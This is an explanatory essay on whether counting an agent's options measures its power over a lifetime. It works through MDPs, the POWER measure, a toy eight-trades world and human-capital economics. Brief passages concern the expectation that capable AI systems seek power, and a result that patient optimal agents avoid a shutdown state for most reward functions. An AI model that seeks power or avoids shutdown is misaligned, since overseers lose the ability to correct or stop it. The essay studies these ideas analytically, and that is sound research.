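# Why counting an agent's options does not measure what it can do over its lifetime

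## Does a newborn have more power than an adult?

In research on artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that acts towards goals, such as a person, an animal or a program, and its power is roughly its ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Many researchers expect capable AI systems to gather power whatever their goals, and nobody can test that expectation without defining power. Most proposed measures start from the agent's options, meaning the actions it could take, the situations it could reach, or the ways its future could go. This is a natural place to start, because someone with money, friends and free time has more options than someone without them, and usually gets more done. But an adult can cook a meal or cross a city, and a newborn can do neither. If power were just a matter of options, the newborn should still have more of it, because it has nearly a whole life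 ahead and has ruled nothing out, while the adult has fewer years left and has made many choices that nobody can undo.

The objection came up in 2022, in the comments on a post about instrumental convergence by Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI. Instrumental convergence is the idea that intelligent systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue similar sub-goals, such as staying alive or acquiring resources. Alex Turner and colleagues had already defined power formally, as POWER, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). Roughly, the POWER of a situation is how well an agent starting there could do in future if it acted as well as possible, averaged over many goals it might have. Harris computed POWER for agents in small mazes and found that it was high where the agent had many options close by and low in dead ends.

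One of a reader's three doubts about tying power to options concerned age. The reader argued that because lives are finite and every decision locks a person into something new, a person "can only decrease in power over the course of their life" in terms of "raw optionality". The reader allowed that some accomplishments might raise a person's capacity by more than the lost options were worth, but thought such accomplishments improbable and asked whether babies wouldn't still have more power than adults.

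Harris accepted the reasoning and suggested an experiment in which the rules of the maze move the agent to a "death" state after N turns, where it stays permanently. Harris thought this would be relatively easy to run. *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022) then continued the series with questions of scale and physical interaction, and the post after that announced POWERplay, an open-source toolkit for experiments of this sort.

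Harris conceded the point for only one measure, in one kind of world. Whether a given measure puts the baby ahead depends on four choices that its designer makes, often without saying so: how long the agent has, whose decisions the calculation assumes, where the model represents the agent's skill, and how different goals are weighted against each other.

### States, actions and policies

The standard model of an agent making decisions over time is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Harris's smallest world, a three-by-three grid with one agent, is an example. A state fully describes the situation at one moment, which here means the cell the agent occupies. An action is something the agent can do from a state, which here means moving to a neighbouring cell or staying put. A transition rule gives the chance of each possible next state for each state and action. "Markov" means that these chances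 depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

A reward function assigns a number to each state, and so represents a goal. If the top right cell has the highest number, the goal is to reach that cell and stay there. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in each state. For a given reward function, the value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect to collect by following the policy from that state. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* begins its definitions with a "rewardless MDP", which is the same setup without a specified reward function. This suits a theory of power, which is concerned with how well placed an agent is to achieve many goals rather than how well it does at one.

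A discount factor or a horizon can be used to account for time. A discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's value once for each step of delay, so a reward n steps away is weighted by γⁿ. At γ = 0.99, a reward ten steps away keeps about 90% of its value. At γ = 0.01, a reward only two steps away keeps a ten-thousandth. A horizon is the number of steps within which results count, and later results are ignored. For a mortal agent, the longest horizon that makes sense is its remaining lifespan.

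Harris compared two junctions in a maze that offered the agent the same number of immediate moves. From one, the far corner of the maze was at least ten steps away; from the other, no cell was more than seven steps away. At a discount factor of γ = 0.01, the two had about equal POWER because the agent in effect cared only about the next move. At γ = 0.99, with the same maze and the same moves, POWER was concentrated in a few cells near the middle. A researcher who wants to rank a newborn against an adult must likewise say how far ahead results count, since the newborn's main advantage is having more time left.

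Harris's death experiment, in which an agent in a maze dies after N turns, fits the model only if the state includes the turn count, because transition probabilities depend on the present state alone. Standing in the middle with nine turns left is then a different state from standing there with two. With this change, much of the result follows without running the experiment. Suppose that rewards are never negative and that death has a value of zero. An agent with nine turns left can copy the best plan of an agent on the same cell with eight, and still have a turn left over. POWER on any given cell therefore never rises with age. An old agent in the middle of the maze may have more POWER than a young one in a dead end, especially if both are short-sighted, but only because of its position.

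So the experiment would support the reader's view, but only because nothing in the maze corresponds to growing up. The agent cannot get stronger, save money or learn a trade. It does not learn to make decisions either, because Harris used only optimal policies, which a standard procedure called value iteration computes for each reward function. This fits poorly with the everyday example Harris used to introduce POWER. The post suggests that a person who did not yet know their goal would acquire wealth, build social connections and learn about subjects likely to matter later. Adults have these things and babies lack them, but a maze with a death state models only the limited time an agent has left.

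### Options and capability

The word "option" also has several meanings, and the argument about babies switches between them. An option can be an action the agent could take next, a state it could eventually reach, or a complete course of action for the rest of its lifetime.

These counts don't always change together, as the three-by-three grid shows. An agent in the corner has three next actions (two moves, or staying put) and an agent in the centre has five. Within two steps, the corner agent can reach six cells, counting its own, and the centre agent can reach all nine. Within four steps, both can reach all nine, so they no longer differ in reachable states, though they still differ in next actions. If we count whole futures instead, there are 11 possible two-step courses of action from the corner and 21 from the centre, and both numbers grow with each added step.

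The commenter's claim that every decision locks us in was about whole futures. It is much less obvious for next actions, since a baby in a cot has few of them and an adult with a car, a bank account and a telephone has many.

The three counts are the same for any agent standing on the cell. An option count is the number of actions, states or futures open to an agent, not weighted by how likely the agent is to bring each one about. Capability is how well the agent would attain a range of goals if it pursued them. Suppose a bicycle lock has four dials of ten digits each. Its owner and a stranger are equal by any option count, because both can turn the same dials, choose from the same 10,000 settings and reach the state where the lock is open. But if each has one try, the owner will open the lock, while the stranger has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening it.

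Everyday speech hides the difference because "can" has both meanings. The stranger can open the lock in the sense that some sequence of finger movements they are able to make would open it, but not in the sense that matters to the owner. Much of the disagreement over whether babies are powerful comes from using the first sense to measure power and the second to judge the result.

The formal measures go further than plain counting, and they fall into three families:

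- Reachability is the discounted chance of getting from one state to another under the best possible policy.
- Attainable utility is the value an agent can obtain from a state for a given reward function; POWER belongs here, as a normalised average of optimal values over many reward functions.
- Empowerment is the greatest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into its future states.

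Each of them is meant to track capability more closely than a bare count does. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes the connection explicit. The optimal value of a state for one reward function captures the agent's ability to achieve that one goal, and the average over many reward functions captures its ability to achieve a range of goals. This is nearly the definition of capability given above, except that it assumes the agent follows the best possible policy. For the bicycle lock, that policy dials the right four digits at once, so the calculation would rate the stranger as fully able to open the lock without knowing the combination.

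### The eight-trades example

Real lives are too complicated to settle which measures rank the adult above the newborn, but a small invented world can contain the same tension and be simple enough to work through by hand.

In the eight-trades example, a life lasts ten steps. Each of the eight trades has one goal, such as building a sound table for carpentry or baking a good loaf for baking. At every step, the agent chooses one trade and either trains in it or attempts its goal. The agent therefore has the same sixteen actions available at every step, eight of each kind.

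Four steps of training in a trade make every later attempt in that trade succeed. Without all four, each attempt has a 5% chance of success, so an agent with three steps of carpentry training does no better at carpentry than an agent with none. The four steps need not be consecutive, skill never fades, and attempts are independent. An agent attains a goal if at least one attempt at it succeeds during the agent's lifetime.

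Three agents at different ages serve for comparison.

| Agent | Steps already spent | Steps left | Trades mastered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 0 | 10 | none |
| Adult | 4, all in training | 6 | one |
| Elder | 8, all in training | 2 | two |

The numbers come from a simplified case in which learning one trade never makes another easier to learn, nobody employs anybody else, and a choice rules out others only by using up time. Learning a single trade takes two fifths of a life, which is very long, though perhaps not absurd for a surgeon. The case still includes the exchange central to the objection, in which the adult gave up four steps it can't get back and gained one thing it can do without fail.

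If somebody needs a table at the next step, the adult carpenter can help and the newborn is nearly useless. It is less clear which has more power over a whole life. The newborn could spend its next four steps on carpentry and would then be exactly where the adult is now, with six steps left and one trade. It could also reach the same position in any of the seven other trades, whereas the adult can never get back to where the newborn is. This is decisive for someone who thinks of power as potential, but someone who thinks of it as capability will want to know whether the newborn would in fact spend those four steps on carpentry. A newborn that picked among its sixteen actions at random would very seldom do so.

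The elder makes the comparison harder because it has the most skill of the three but the least time to use it. A measure based only on skill would rank the elder highest.

### Skill in the state and skill in the policy

In the example as it stands, skill is part of the state. A full description of the agent's situation lists the steps left, the goals already attained and the number of training steps completed in each trade. The newborn and the adult are therefore in different states, and the transition rule gives the same action, "attempt carpentry", a different chance of success in each. The adult is certain to finish a table, while the newborn succeeds one time in twenty.

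The same behaviour fits a second description. Suppose there are twenty ways to cut a joint and only one of them holds. A beginner picks a cut at random on each attempt and so succeeds one time in twenty. After four steps of practice, the agent habitually chooses the right cut. An onlooker couldn't tell this from the original example, because the success rates are the same at every age. But here the wood, the tools and the body can be identical for the two, and the state need not include training. Beginner and master differ only in their policy, the rule each uses to pick a cut.

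A calculation that assumes the best possible policy gives very different results for these two worlds. If training is part of the state, even a perfect decision-maker in the newborn's position fails nineteen times out of twenty until it has trained, because the state affects what the action brings about. If training only shapes the policy, a perfect decision-maker makes the right cut on the first day of its life. The calculation then treats the newborn as if it already had the skill, just as it treated the stranger as if they knew the code to the lock. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* makes some allowance for this by defining "Suboptimal POWER" in its appendix, in addition to its main definition, for agents whose policies fall short of the best.

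To tell whether a skill belongs to an agent's state or its policy, one can imagine an ideal decision-maker taking control of the agent's body, with the body and surroundings unchanged. An infant's body still could not lift a sack of flour, however well the decision-maker chose its movements, so muscle strength is part of the state. The decision-maker would already act on the code to a lock, so knowing the code is part of the policy. But memory can be counted as part of either, depending on how the modeller describes the state. If the state includes what a person remembers, and the decision-maker can act only on that, then the lock's owner and a stranger who doesn't know the code are in different states, and the decision-maker would not know the code when controlling the stranger's body. If the state includes only the lock and the hands, the decision-maker would know the code in either person's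 body.

Like memory, the weights of a neural network, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the network responds to an input, can be treated as part of either the state or the policy. When a finished network plays chess, its weights stay fixed and are its policy, because they determine which move it makes in each position. A researcher who models the training run will put the weights in the state instead, since they change from step to step and what the network does next depends on them. Under the researcher's description, a trained network and an untrained copy facing the same chess position are in different states. When the weights are treated as the policy, the two networks are in the same state with different policies, so a measure that scores states and assumes the best policy must give both the same score.

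## Why does the number of open futures fall as life goes on?

Part of the commenter's claim about babies and adults is true. The set of states an agent can ever reach may shrink or stay the same as it ages, but it never grows, whatever the agent learns. Suppose an agent in state s later arrives in state s′, and can still reach some state x from there. Then it could also have reached x from s, by going through s′. So every state open to the older agent was already open to the younger one.

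A state counts as reachable here if the agent has a nonzero chance of getting there, in any number of steps and with no discount for delay. If the agent had to be certain of getting there, the set of reachable states could grow. Suppose one applicant in a hundred wins a scholarship, and only winners can attend a certain college. No applicant can be sure of attending before the draw, but the winner can afterwards. Under the definition used here, the draw adds no reachable states, because every state the winner can reach afterwards was already possible.

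The same reasoning applies to whole futures. Adding the step from s to s′ to the start of any future from s′ gives a future from s. Different futures from s′ give different futures from s, so s has at least as many, and it has more if the agent had any alternative to the step it took. This holds even for an agent that can lengthen its own life. Someone who eats well at forty may live longer than someone who doesn't, but that person's futures at birth already included the ones in which they eat well at forty.

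### How fast the count falls

An agent that has b actions at every step and lives for T steps has b^(T−t) action sequences left at age t, because each remaining step multiplies the count by b. These counts get large quickly, so it is easier to give their base-2 logarithms, in bits. In the eight-trades example, b is 16 and T is 10, so each remaining step is worth 4 bits.

| Agent | Steps left | Action sequences left | In bits | Trades mastered |
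|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 10 | about 1.1 trillion | 40 | 0 |
| Adult | 6 | about 16.8 million | 24 | 1 |
| Elder | 2 | 256 | 8 | 2 |

In this world, the number of remaining sequences depends only on the agent's age. An agent loses 4 bits at every step, whether it trains, works or wastes its time. The count falls as skill rises, but the rise in skill doesn't cause the fall. If the adult had spent its first four steps on one step of training in each of four trades, it would have mastered none of them and would have the same 24 bits left.

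Many of these sequences also lead to nearly the same life. Swapping two training steps produces a new sequence but leaves the agent with the same trades. A coarser count includes only the different combinations of trades the agent could have mastered by the time it dies. The newborn could end with no trade, any one of eight, or any of 28 pairs, which makes 37 combinations. (Reaching a third trade would take twelve steps.) An adult carpenter could end with carpentry alone or with carpentry and one of seven other trades, which makes eight. The elder can only end with the pair it already has, which makes one. This count also falls with age, which follows from the proof.

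### Irreversible moves and finite lives

The commenter's argument runs together two causes, irreversible choices and a finite life. Either can reduce the number of open futures without the other.

Making the agents in the eight-trades example immortal isolates the effect of irreversibility. An immortal newborn could eventually have any of the 256 combinations of the eight trades. An immortal carpenter can reach only 128 of them, because skills never fade in this world and it can't stop being a carpenter. An immortal agent with two trades can reach 64. So even an agent with unlimited time loses reachable states as it learns, but here it loses only the chance to be without a skill, which few people would miss. The mortal agents, whose counts fall from 37 to 8 to 1, also lose combinations they no longer have time to learn. A mortal carpenter, for example, can no longer become both a baker and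 a tailor.

Harris's three-by-three grid shows that a finite life alone can reduce an agent's open futures, even when the agent can always walk back to the previous cell. Suppose it stands in a corner with two steps left to live. If it spends one of them staying where it is, its possible courses of action fall from 11 to three, and the cells it can reach fall from six to three, only because it has less time left.

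Irreversibility also comes in degrees. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue that vulnerability and mortality could help artificial agents to generalise and to care for others. They treat the irreversibility of a change as proportional to the time and energy needed to undo it. For example, it is much easier to put the lid back on a glass jar than to repair a smashed one. They treat death as infinitely irreversible for the agent that dies. They also describe regions that an agent cannot leave "even given infinite time", so a change can be irreversible without killing the agent.

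Degrees of reversibility matter for a mortal agent because they connect the two causes. A mistake that takes five years to repair is reversible for someone with thirty years left but not for someone with four. Counting everything an immortal agent could ever reach would leave out this difference, because a state that takes a century to restore would count the same as one that takes a minute.

### Counts that can rise

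None of this applies to an agent's next actions, or to the states it can reach within a fixed number of steps. Let R_k(s) be the set of states within k steps of s. When the agent moves from s to s′, everything within k steps of s′ was within k+1 steps of s, so R_k(s′) lies inside R_{k+1}(s). But R_k(s′) need not lie inside R_k(s), and it may well be larger. An agent that walks from the corner of Harris's grid to the centre has more next actions and can reach more states within a few steps. Similarly, a child who learns to walk can then get to the kitchen within a minute.

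A fixed window of k steps moves with the agent, while a window covering the rest of its life gets one step shorter with every step it takes. If the agent has k steps left at state s and moves to s′, anything it can reach in the remaining k−1 steps was already within k steps of s, so the count can't rise. An adult can therefore have more options than a newborn for this afternoon but fewer for the rest of its life. The commenter is right about whole lives, but if power means what a person could do this week, there is no reason to expect it to decline from birth.

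POWER behaves like the short-window count when the agent is extremely short-sighted. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* proves that, in the limit as γ goes to zero, if each move has only one possible outcome, an action leads to the most POWER exactly when it leads to the state with the most possible next states. If every cell's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the best of n cells has an average reward of n/(n+1). The corner of the grid, with three possible next cells, then has a POWER of 0.75, and the centre, with five, has 0.83.

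### From open futures to optimal value

Lemma 4.8 in the sixth version of *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* limits how far POWER can avoid the decline for longer-sighted agents. Harris's maze contained nothing like growing up, so a world with trades to learn might give an adult more POWER than a child, but only within that limit.

In that version, every state's reward is an independent draw from one distribution, X, between 0 and 1. Its average, E[X], is 0.5 if all values are equally likely. POWER is on the scale of an average reward per step, so it is never above 1, and another lemma shows that it is never below E[X]. For any state s, where s′ is the state that follows action a, Lemma 4.8 states:

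POWER(s, γ) ≥ (1−γ) · E[X] + γ · max over a of E[POWER(s′, γ)]

The right-hand side is what the agent would get on average if it took the same first action whatever its goal, then pursued that goal as well as it could from the next state onwards. It would collect an average reward of E[X] on arriving in that state, with weight 1−γ, and then the state's POWER, with weight γ. An optimal agent can suit its first action to its goal, so it does at least as well. Mathematically, an average of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the averages. A later version of the paper extends the lemma to rewards whose averages differ between states.

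POWER today therefore already includes POWER tomorrow at a discount, much as the newborn's futures include the adult's. At γ = 1 the discount disappears, and POWER today is at least as great as the expected POWER after any action. So if the agent can stay where it is, no other action leads to more POWER on average (Theorem F.41).

An agent can seek power even while its POWER falls, because the paper defines power-seeking by comparing actions with one another. One action seeks more POWER than another if it leads to states with more POWER on average, and both may leave the agent with less than it has now. At γ = 1, a power-seeking agent can at best expect to keep the POWER it has.

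An agent can still gain POWER by luck. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a state where every action has an equal chance of leading to a state of high POWER or one of low POWER. At γ = 1, the agent's POWER beforehand is halfway between the two, so half of such agents gain POWER, half lose it, and the average stays the same. The scholarship winner likewise has more POWER than before the draw, but no more than the draw made possible.

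The thesis also shows that in a world without irreversible moves, where every state can reach every other, all states have the same POWER at γ = 1. An immortal and perfectly patient agent in such a world would never gain or lose POWER. With a discount factor slightly below 1, POWER varies a little between states. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, two states that can reach each other with certainty in one step differ in POWER by at most 1−γ, which is 0.01 at γ = 0.99. If a patient agent's POWER drops by much more than that in a step whose outcome was certain, the agent has done something it can't immediately reverse.

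### How much POWER can rise in a lifetime

Below γ = 1, POWER can rise with age, and Lemma 4.8 also limits by how much. For one step with a certain outcome, rearranging the lemma shows that the amount by which POWER exceeds E[X] can grow by a factor of at most 1/γ. Applying this L times gives a bound for a life of L such steps:

later POWER ≤ E[X] + (earlier POWER − E[X]) / γ^L

Suppose E[X] is 0.5 and a newborn has a POWER of 0.6. At γ = 0.99, γ^20 is about 0.82, so after twenty steps the agent's POWER can be at most about 0.62. This limit holds in any world that fits the model, including one where the agent can go to school, save money and build muscle. At γ = 0.9, γ^20 is only about 0.12 and the upper bound is about 1.32, which rules nothing out because POWER can't exceed 1. With these starting values, the bound first exceeds 1 after 16 steps at γ = 0.9 and after 161 steps at γ = 0.99.

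How strict the bound is depends on γ^L, the weight a newborn agent gives to a reward L steps away. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward twenty years away has a weight of about 0.82 if a step is a year, but practically zero if a step is a day, because twenty years contain about 7,300 days. So the bound is strict only for an agent that, at birth, gives nearly full weight to what will happen when it has grown up.

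The paper shows that agents can gain as much POWER as the bound allows. If each state in a chain has only one possible next state, Lemma 4.8 holds with equality at every link. For example, suppose childhood is a corridor of ten steps with no choices, which opens into a room where the agent's POWER is 0.8. At γ = 0.9, the agent's POWER is about 0.60 at the entrance to the corridor and rises to 0.8 as it walks forward.

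This rise occurs because the agent's options are now closer, though it had all of them at the entrance. The same is true of training if the state includes skill. The newborn's POWER already includes everything it could do after training, with a lower weight because of the delay. So even a more capable adult can come out well ahead after a series of steps with certain outcomes only if the calculation assumes that the newborn is impatient.

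### What a death state does to POWER

The argument that POWER never rises with age in Harris's death experiment assumes that death has a value of zero. But in the standard form of POWER, death is a state like any other, so its reward is also drawn at random, and the agent keeps receiving it forever.

As an agent becomes more patient and γ approaches 1, its finite life loses all weight relative to the endless time after it. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* shows that POWER at γ = 1 depends only on the long-run patterns of states the agent can end up in. If every life ends in the same death state, there is only one such pattern, so the newborn, the adult, the elder and an agent that is already dead all have a POWER of E[X]. Christov-Moore and colleagues point out that an agent in a terminal state has, by contrast, zero empowerment, because none of its actions affects what follows.

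The newborn does come out ahead at intermediate discount factors. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* gives an exact formula for worlds where all the states an agent could be in at a given time lead to the same next states:

POWER = (1−γ) × the sum over t = 1, 2, 3, … of γ^(t−1) × E[best of n_t draws from X]

Here n_t is the number of states the agent can reach in exactly t steps. Suppose there are nine rooms, and a living agent can go from any room to any other or stay where it is. After m steps it dies. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of nine rooms is worth 0.9 on average and the single death state 0.5, so the formula reduces to 0.9 − 0.4γ^m. For agents with the same number of steps left as the three in the eight-trades example, this gives:

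| Discount factor | Newborn (10 steps left) | Adult (6 steps left) | Elder (2 steps left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| close to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The newborn's lead over the elder peaks at 0.21, when γ is about 0.82. It disappears as γ approaches 0, because a very short-sighted agent isn't affected by a death two steps away. It also disappears as γ approaches 1, because nearly everything that counts for a very far-sighted agent happens after death.

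The newborn also scores highest if we drop the discount, count death as zero and add up the reward collected while alive. The newborn can then expect 9.0, the adult 5.4 and the elder 1.8. These totals differ only because the three have different amounts of time left. Each expects 0.9 per remaining step, so dividing by the steps left makes them equally powerful.

The result also depends on treating death as a single final state. Suppose instead that the final state in the eight-trades example records which trades the agent had mastered. The newborn then has 37 possible final states, the adult eight and the elder one. If the reward for each final state is drawn uniformly at random, POWER as γ approaches 1 is 0.97 for the newborn, 0.89 for the adult and 0.50 for the elder. The patient newborn again has the most POWER because it can reach the most final states. But this average gives the goal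 of dying with no trade mastered as much weight as the goal of dying with two mastered.

No action can prevent death in Harris's proposal, which also matters. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* discusses an example with eleven states in which an agent could remain forever, one of which represents shutdown. A sufficiently patient optimal agent avoids shutdown for ten elevenths of reward functions, but this result requires that the agent be able to stay out of the shutdown state indefinitely. If all agents must enter the same final state after N turns, a perfectly patient agent cannot gain POWER by anything it does beforehand.

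Nobody seems to have published a run of Harris's experiment. The closest published work may be *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022), which studies agents whose only aim is to make their future paths of actions and states as varied as possible. It measures variety by entropy, which is the logarithm of the number of paths when all are equally likely. An agent in the eight-trades example that chose among its sixteen actions with equal probability would have 40, 24 or 8 bits of entropy in its remaining actions, the same as the counts given above. An agent in a death state can only stay there, so its future entropy is zero. The agents therefore avoid death without a separate reward for surviving. The paper doesn't compare agents of different ages.

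*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) objects to this treatment of death. When an organism dies, the boundary between it and its surroundings breaks down, and physical entropy rises. On this view, equating a lack of available actions with low entropy is plausible only in toy scenarios. An agent that really maximised entropy should find death attractive, unless its designer had built in a distinction between the agent and its environment. This is a fair criticism of measures based on the variety of future states, but it doesn't affect the count of action sequences, because a dead agent doesn't choose the arrangements its matter later takes.

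## How can an agent lose options and become more able?

In the eight-trades example, the number of open futures falls at the same rate however an agent spends its time, but whether the agent becomes more able depends on what it does with that time.

### Time spent on learning

Economists call skills and knowledge human capital when they treat them as a stock that produces earnings. Ben-Porath (1967), in *The Production of Human Capital and the Life Cycle of Earnings*, worked out how someone who knows when their life will end should divide it between earning and learning. A person with a stock K who worked all the time would earn a₀K, where a₀ is the market price of one unit's services. A person who spends a fraction s of their time learning earns only a₀(1−s)K, but produces new human capital at the rate

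Q = β₀ · (sK)^β₁ · D^β₂

Here D is what the learner buys, such as tuition or vitamin pills. The exponents β₁ and β₂ sum to less than 1, so doubling both inputs yields less than double the output. K appears on the right-hand side because existing skill helps produce new skill. The stock of skill also deteriorates at a rate δ, so it grows by Q − δK.

How much a person should learn depends on what another unit of skill will earn over the rest of their life. With an interest rate r and T − t years left, that is

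P = a₀/(r+δ) · (1 − e^(−(r+δ)(T−t)))

At 5% interest and with no deterioration, a unit of skill is worth 17.3 times its yearly pay to someone with forty years left, 7.9 times to someone with ten, and 1.9 times to someone with two. Each further unit costs more to produce than the one before, so a person should learn until the next unit costs as much as it is worth. They should therefore learn less each year as fewer years remain. If the two exponents sum to a half, a person with ten years left should produce 45% as much new skill per year as they did with forty left, and spend about a fifth as much on it.

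At the start of life, K may be so small that even full-time learning produces less than the amount worth producing. In the model, the agent then begins with a period of full-time learning and no earnings, followed by a long period of both working and learning, with learning falling to zero at T. The eight-trades example contains a cruder version of the same rule. With five steps left, an agent that trains for four is certain to build a table on the fifth, whereas five untrained attempts would give it a 23% chance. With four steps left, training would leave no time to build anything, so the agent should attempt the table untrained.

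Ben-Porath also separates two quantities that are treated as one in the argument about babies. The first, K, determines what a person could earn today. The second, which Ben-Porath calls "human wealth", is the present value of everything they will earn, less what they will spend on learning. Human wealth depends on how long the person will live, so it includes potential. While a student earns nothing and pays no fees, their wealth grows at exactly the rate of interest, only because their future pay is getting closer. An agent's POWER rises for the same reason as it walks down a corridor towards a room full of choices. At zero interest, wealth can't rise in any year when the person earns at least as much as they spend on learning. A newborn would then have more human wealth than the surgeon it becomes, even though the surgeon has the higher K.

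### Evidence from ages and earnings

The prediction about horizons is hard to test, because people who expect long lives differ from others in many ways. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, compared people who had started out with the same risk of Huntington disease, an inherited and fatal disorder of the nervous system. Those who turned out to carry the mutation completed less education and less job training. The elasticity of college attendance with respect to life expectancy was around 1.0, so a 10% shorter life expectancy went with about 10% lower attendance. Early symptoms might explain part of the gap, but the disease usually appears well after college age.

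Workers seem to give up some current earnings to build skills that raise their later earnings, rather than gaining skills only as a by-product of work. In *Understanding Wage Growth*, Belley (2017) found that workers with stronger incentives to build skills had faster wage growth than others with the same hours and past wages.

Learning declines less smoothly with age than in Ben-Porath's model. Ma, Nakab and Vidart (2022), in *How do Workers Learn?*, found in German and American surveys that learning from colleagues falls with experience, while outside training rises until mid-career and then falls. They argue that outside training rises because workers who have overtaken most of their colleagues have to learn elsewhere. They attribute the later fall partly to workers having fewer working years left, as Ben-Porath would, and partly to the higher cost of taking a skilled worker away from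 work.

Earnings follow roughly the path the model predicts. These are the median weekly earnings of full-time American employees in the third quarter of 2026, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Median usual weekly earnings of full-time wage and salary workers* (2026):

| Age | Median weekly earnings |
|---|---|
| 16–19 | $682 |
| 20–24 | $802 |
| 25–34 | $1,173 |
| 35–44 | $1,414 |
| 45–54 | $1,407 |
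| 55–64 | $1,376 |
| 65 and over | $1,165 |

The table compares different people at one moment, and it leaves out everyone who has retired or works part-time, so it doesn't trace any one person's career. Studies that follow people or generations through time also find growth, but the amount varies widely. Kong, Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke (2018), in *Explaining Cross-Cohort Differences in Life-Cycle Earnings*, report that college-educated workers who entered the labour market in 1940 earned four times as much at 55 as at 25. For those who entered in 1980, the figure was 2.6 times, and for workers without a college education who entered that year, it was 1.5 times.

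Some people hardly gain at all. *Why Do Wages Grow Faster for Educated Workers?* (Deming, 2023) cites estimates that American earnings rise by 60% between ages 25 and 55 for the median worker, but barely rise at the 25th percentile. Deming's own analysis links the difference to the kind of work. Over the same 15 years in a job, real wages rose by more than 20% in relatively non-routine occupations, but hardly grew after the fourth year in very routine ones.

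Earnings are an imperfect measure of capability. In Ben-Porath's model, people forgo pay while they learn, so their earnings understate what they could earn, and the gap closes as they stop learning. If skills deteriorate, earnings peak after earning capacity has begun to fall. Capacity would then peak somewhat before the earnings peak in the table, though still decades after birth.

### Skills that make other skills cheaper

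In Ben-Porath's model a unit of skill is the same at any age. Cunha and Heckman (2007), in *The Technology of Skill Formation*, divide childhood into stages, each with its own way of turning investment into skill. A child's skills at the next stage are

θ_{t+1} = f_t(h, θ_t, I_t)

where θ_t stands for present skills, I_t for what the parents invest, and h for the parents' own characteristics. Two properties of f_t do most of the work. Self-productivity means that more skill now leads to more skill later, even with the same investment. Dynamic complementarity means that more skill now makes later investment more productive, so a child who can read gets more out of a history lesson.

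With two stages of childhood, adult skill depends on early investment I₁ and late investment I₂ through the expression

[w·I₁^φ + (1−w)·I₂^φ]^(1/φ)

The weight w reflects how much early investment matters, and φ, which is at most 1, reflects how well early and late investment can replace each other. Suppose w is a half and the parents have ten units to invest. At φ = 1, any split gives 5. At φ = −1, an even split still gives 5, but one unit early and nine late give 1.8, and a child who got one early unit stays below 2 however much the parents invest later. Early investment is likewise largely wasted without later investment. Cunha and Heckman use this to explain why the gains from Head Start, an American preschool programme, faded among minority children who returned to poor environments.

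They also derive the best ratio of early to late investment for parents who can borrow freely at interest rate r:

I₁/I₂ = [w / ((1−w)(1+r))]^(1/(1−φ))

With w = 0.7 and no interest, parents should invest about 5.4 times as much early as late when φ is 0.5, but only 1.5 times as much when φ is −1. If investment at each stage depends on the other to be effective, parents shouldn't neglect the second stage even when the first is very productive.

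The best recent test comes from a home-visiting programme in Huachi county, one of the poorest areas of China. Heckman, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Complementarity*, used the fact that all the children joined at the same time but at different ages. Every child of a given age got the same weekly lesson, so one two-year-old might come to it with months of earlier lessons and another with none. Visitors recorded the children's skills every week. Earlier skills sped up later learning for children of low and normal ability, but not for high-ability children, because they had mostly mastered the material at the start of each level.

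Complementarity doesn't always hold. Agostinelli and Wiswall, in *Estimating the Technology of Children's Skill Formation*, estimate that at ages five and six, investment does more for American children with fewer skills. Heckman and colleagues accept that complementarity may be negative at early ages and turn positive later. Skills probably make one another easier to acquire over a whole childhood, but not at every stage or for every child.

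The eight-trades example leaves this out, since every trade takes four steps to learn. If learning one trade cut the training for any other to two steps, the adult carpenter could become a baker in two steps. An untrained agent of the same age would still need four, even though both would have 24 bits of open futures.

### Having an action and being able to use it

Knowledge can raise capability without changing the available actions, as with the code to the bicycle lock. How much it adds depends on how many attempts the agent gets. Suppose a safe also has 10,000 combinations, and each takes ten seconds to dial. A stranger trying every combination will open it within 28 hours, and after about 14 on average. With only one hour, the stranger has a 3.6% chance of opening it. If the safe locks for good after three wrong attempts, the chance is 0.03%.

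The safe's owner could still dial any combination, but knowing the code narrows what the owner actually does. A stranger's first attempt could be any of the 10,000 combinations, about 13.3 bits of variety, while the owner always dials the same one. An observer who measured power by variety of behaviour would rank the stranger higher.

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether ability is a kind of possibility. Anthony Kenny argued in *Will, Freedom and Power* (1975) that it isn't, because the two obey different logical rules. Whatever happens is possible, but a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime does not thereby have the ability to hit it. Also, if it is possible that one of two things will happen, at least one of them is possible. But someone may be able to pick a card that is red or black from a shuffled pack without being able to pick a red one on request, or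 a black one. Similarly, the stranger at the safe can dial one of the 10,000 combinations but cannot bring about a particular result, such as an open door, by choosing one.

We can defend the link with possibility by varying the facts we hold fixed. David Lewis, in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976), pointed out that if we consider only the larynx and nervous system, a human who has never learned Finnish can speak it and an ape can't. If we consider more facts, the human can't either. This explains why "can" is ambiguous, but it deals less well with luck, because even a complete description of the stranger's ignorance is compatible with a correct guess.

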